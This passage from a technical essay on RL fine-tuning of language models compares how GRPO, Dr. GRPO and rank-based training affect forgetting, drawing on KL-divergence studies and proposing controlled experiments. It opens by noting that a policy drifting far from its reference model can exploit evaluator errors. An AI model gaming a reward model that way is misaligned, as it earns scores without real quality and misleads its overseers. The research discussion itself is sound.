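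The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed reference model instead of training a policy. Selecting the best of 8,192 responses corresponds to a KL divergence of 8, whereas Dr. GRPO's gold score peaked at a divergence of about 100 in Ono and colleagues' experiments on Pythia 1B. A policy that far from the reference model can exploit evaluator errors that the reference model's responses would almost never trigger, so the new scaling law may overestimate how well reinforcement learning performs.

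## Whether ranks reduce forgetting

Forgetting, the loss of abilities that training did not target, can occur even if the evaluator makes no mistakes. Ranks could reduce it if they kept the policy closer to its starting point than scores do, or increase it if they moved the policy further away. The most relevant evidence is indirect and comes from research on why reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers.

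### Measuring what a model has lost

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, use two measures. The gain is the rise in accuracy on the task that the model trained on. The drop is the average fall in accuracy on M other tasks:

drop = (1/M) · Σⱼ (accuracy before − accuracy after)

A negative drop means the other abilities improved on average, though a gain on one task can hide a loss on another.

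A drop in scores on unrelated benchmarks means little without the gain on the new task, because a model that learned nothing would show no drop. For *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) therefore trained dozens of models with each method, varying the learning rate and other settings. They then compared how well the best models from each method kept their scores on six unrelated benchmarks at the same accuracy on the new task.

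Some drops in score reflect a change in how a model responds rather than lost knowledge. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on example answers to Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, fell from 41.6 per cent to zero, perhaps because it had started to treat every request as a puzzle. To avoid such effects, Shenfeld and colleagues compared models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a scale where 1 means no change, similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

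### KL divergence as a predictor

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best was the KL divergence from the starting model π₀ to the trained policy π, averaged over prompts from the new task:

KL(π₀ ‖ π)

Measuring it requires no data from the old tasks. GRPO's penalty uses the opposite direction, KL(π ‖ π₀), which predicted forgetting almost as well.

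Most of this evidence comes from a small network that learned to tell even digits from odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many policies could be perfectly accurate. Forgetting meant losing accuracy at classifying pictures of clothing, which the network had learned earlier. A quadratic curve in KL(π₀ ‖ π) explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34 to 58 per cent. In language models, the curve explained 71 per cent.

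Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which correct labels in the digit task required the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. A network trained on those labels by supervised fine-tuning forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning usually finds a solution closer to the starting model because it reweights responses that the model already gives, and it therefore has no special protection against forgetting beyond this.

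### The model's own samples

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning mainly in that the policy learns from its own current responses and usually learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on chemistry questions with four methods.

| Method | Source of responses | Treatment of wrong answers | Retention |
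|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Current policy | Makes them less likely | Better |
| 1–0 Reinforce | Current policy | Ignores them | Similar to GRPO |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Another model | Ignores them | Worse |
| SimPO | Other models | Makes them less likely | Similar to supervised fine-tuning |

Methods that took their responses from the same source had similar results, regardless of how they treated wrong answers. GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce also reached the same accuracy as the other two methods with a much smaller KL divergence. SimPO is the most relevant to the debate about ranks because its signal is ordinal and evidently doesn't prevent forgetting when the responses come from a source other than the model being trained.

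The comparison can't show how discarding the gaps between scores affects forgetting, because every answer was either right or wrong. On such tasks, evenly spaced ranks with averaged ties differ from Dr. GRPO's advantages only by a constant factor, which the AdamW optimizer would cancel almost completely. Training on ranks should therefore cause about as much forgetting as Dr. GRPO on pass-or-fail tasks, but whether this holds for graded scores is still unknown.

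Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the model's own samples, using Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, then tested it on the other two tasks, on mathematics and on two sets of safety prompts. The table gives the gain and the drop, in percentage points, for the larger models. REINFORCE is a basic policy-gradient method that uses the reward itself as the advantage, so with rewards of 1 and 0 it reinforces only correct answers, as 1–0 Reinforce does.

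| Model and method | IFEval: gain, drop | MMLU: gain, drop | Countdown: gain, drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, supervised | 25.2, 27.8 | 11.1, 38.5 | 25.5, 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, REINFORCE | 17.8, 7.7 | 8.6, −0.1 | 7.5, −0.8 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4, 3.4 | 14.6, −0.2 | 60.4, −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, supervised | 24.2, 5.6 | 9.4, 14.6 | 10.4, 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, REINFORCE | 5.7, 2.9 | 6.4, −0.6 | 11.9, −0.1 |
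| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0, 0.2 | 8.4, 0.2 | 29.2, −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the form of the advantage affects how much a model learns but not how much it forgets. This fits the results on MMLU and Countdown, where neither reinforcement learning method caused noticeable forgetting. It fits instruction following less well, because REINFORCE made the Llama model forget more than twice as much as GRPO did, for almost the same gain. The form of the advantage may therefore matter on tasks where reinforcement learning does cause forgetting.

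GRPO without a KL penalty had about the same gains and drops as GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.05, except in Llama models trained on instruction following.

Fresh samples mattered much more. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from the starting model still caused severe forgetting, but drawing new answers from the current model at the start of each epoch mostly prevented it. This complicates Shenfeld and colleagues' theory, in which the starting model's correct answers form the distribution closest to that model that always succeeds. Training repeatedly on a few stored answers moved the policy well past that distribution. After training on MMLU, the smallest Llama model had a KL divergence of 39 with stored answers and 4 with GRPO.

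### Limits of the link between KL and forgetting

Across all of Chen and colleagues' models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and the drop was only 0.52. GRPO on Countdown moved the smallest Llama model by a KL divergence of 71 without any drop, while supervised fine-tuning of a small Qwen model on its own MMLU answers produced a divergence of only 3 and a drop of 14 points. Pooling the tasks probably weakens the correlation, since typical divergences differ so much between tasks. For the two smallest models, GRPO had the lowest divergence and the smallest drop on every task. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also treats KL divergence as an incomplete predictor, and suggests that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it preserves more of the model's internal circuits.

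Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that the divergence should be measured on the old tasks. If D is the average KL divergence per token on an old task's prompts, H the maximum response length and B the range of rewards, the average reward on that task can change by at most

B · √(H · D / 2)

The divergence on new prompts is a good substitute only if the new task resembles the old one.

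They trained vision-language models on five recent and varied reasoning tasks in sequence. Some rewards were graded, such as partial credit for each correct step of a route, so the experiment gives a rare comparison between GRPO, which discards the scale of each group's rewards, and Dr. GRPO, which keeps it. With a 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy under GRPO fell from 59.3 per cent, measured just after training on each task, to 48.5 per cent at the end of the sequence. Under Dr. GRPO it fell from 55.3 to 44.7 per cent. On eleven benchmarks of earlier abilities, the starting model averaged 59.5, the GRPO model 53.1 and the Dr. GRPO model 51.8.

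Keeping the scale therefore made little difference to forgetting. However, the model trained with GRPO also learned more, so the experiment didn't compare the two methods at equal performance. It does show that a model can forget a good deal when trained with reinforcement learning on unfamiliar tasks.

### How far ranks move a policy

These studies suggest that training on ranks will affect forgetting mainly by changing how far the policy moves. That is a concern for GOPO, because its policies drifted faster than GRPO's in Choi and colleagues' summarization runs and ended further from the reference model in the *G3PO* comparison. But GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps on summarization, so it is unclear whether its policy had moved more or less than GRPO's at equal performance.

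Theory doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose a starting model gives three responses equally often, and their true values are 0, 1 and 10. By the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the smallest KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), that raises the average value from 3.7 to 7 is 0.26. Using evenly spaced values of 0, 1 and 2 instead takes 0.28 to reach the same average. But if 0, 1 and 2 are the true values and the evaluator exaggerates the last one to 10, raising the true average from 1 to 1.5 takes 0.20 with even spacing and 0.22 with the evaluator's scores. The better method therefore depends on whether even spacing or the evaluator's spacing matches the true values, and in this example the difference is only about a tenth.

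Near-ties, where responses have almost equal scores, are a bigger concern. With a pass-or-fail reward, updates stop once every response passes, so the policy can settle near its starting point. With graded scores, rank-based training and GRPO, unlike Dr. GRPO, keep making full-sized updates on near-ties, and much of the resulting change in the policy adds KL divergence without improving quality.

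### The missing comparison

Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of forgetting with ranks or signs in place of graded scores. A good test would train the same starting model with the same graded reward model, using Dr. GRPO, GRPO and evenly spaced ranks, over several learning rates and random seeds. The ranks would be rescaled to the same mean square as GRPO's advantages. Each run would stop at the same performance on the trained task, because a method could otherwise seem to forget less when it had only learned less. An evaluator not used in training would judge that performance, so that exploiting the reward model would not count as learning. The test would then compare the drops in untrained abilities and the KL divergence on both new and old prompts.

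The choice of task also matters. GRPO's drops in Chen and colleagues' table are mostly below half a point, so ranks could barely reduce them. A difference would be easier to see on Luo and colleagues' tasks.

### A few large updates or many ordinary ones

Ranks could still help by preventing rare, very large updates. Shenfeld and colleagues found that, in the digit task, training steps that caused a larger KL change also tended to point more in the direction that increased the error on clothing pictures. Large steps are also disproportionately harmful when their direction is random, because each step adds its squared length to the expected squared distance from the starting point, and KL divergence near that point is roughly proportional to squared distance. One step of ten times the usual length adds the same amount to the expected squared distance as 100 ordinary steps.

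This argument is strongest against Dr. GRPO. In the earlier group of eight, a mistaken score of 90 gives one response an advantage of 77.6. In a batch of 1,024 responses whose advantages are otherwise about 1 in size, that group would nearly triple the noise in the update, unless gradient clipping shortened the update. GRPO already prevents this by dividing by the group's standard deviation, so ranks would help GRPO much less than Dr. GRPO.

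Forgetting can also build up without extreme advantages. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) studied problems within the trained task that a model learns to solve and then forgets. The experiments used Dr. GRPO's advantages on tasks with automatic checks, where right-or-wrong rewards keep every advantage between −1 and 1. When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics, its success rate on each problem peaked an average of 28.2 points above the initial rate, then fell an average of 17.5 points by the end of training. Performance collapsed at high learning rates, and a KL penalty didn't reliably prevent this.

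In another experiment, Shen and colleagues collected successful responses from reinforcement learning runs and used them for supervised fine-tuning, which uses no advantages. In all six settings, models trained on the responses in their original order forgot more than models trained on them in shuffled order. A gradual change in the responses a model trains on can therefore cause forgetting by itself, and limiting outliers wouldn't stop it. Mixing earlier successes back into reinforcement learning reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's forgetting from 17.5 points to 4.5.

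To find out whether large updates also matter, researchers could test untrained abilities every few steps and see whether declines cluster around steps with extreme scores. They could then add occasional false outliers to the reward model's scores. If a model trained on ranks forgot less than one trained with Dr. GRPO at equal performance, and the difference disappeared when Dr. GRPO skipped the updates containing those outliers, the protection would come from preventing large updates. If the difference remained, it would have to come from the even spacing of the ranks in ordinary updates.
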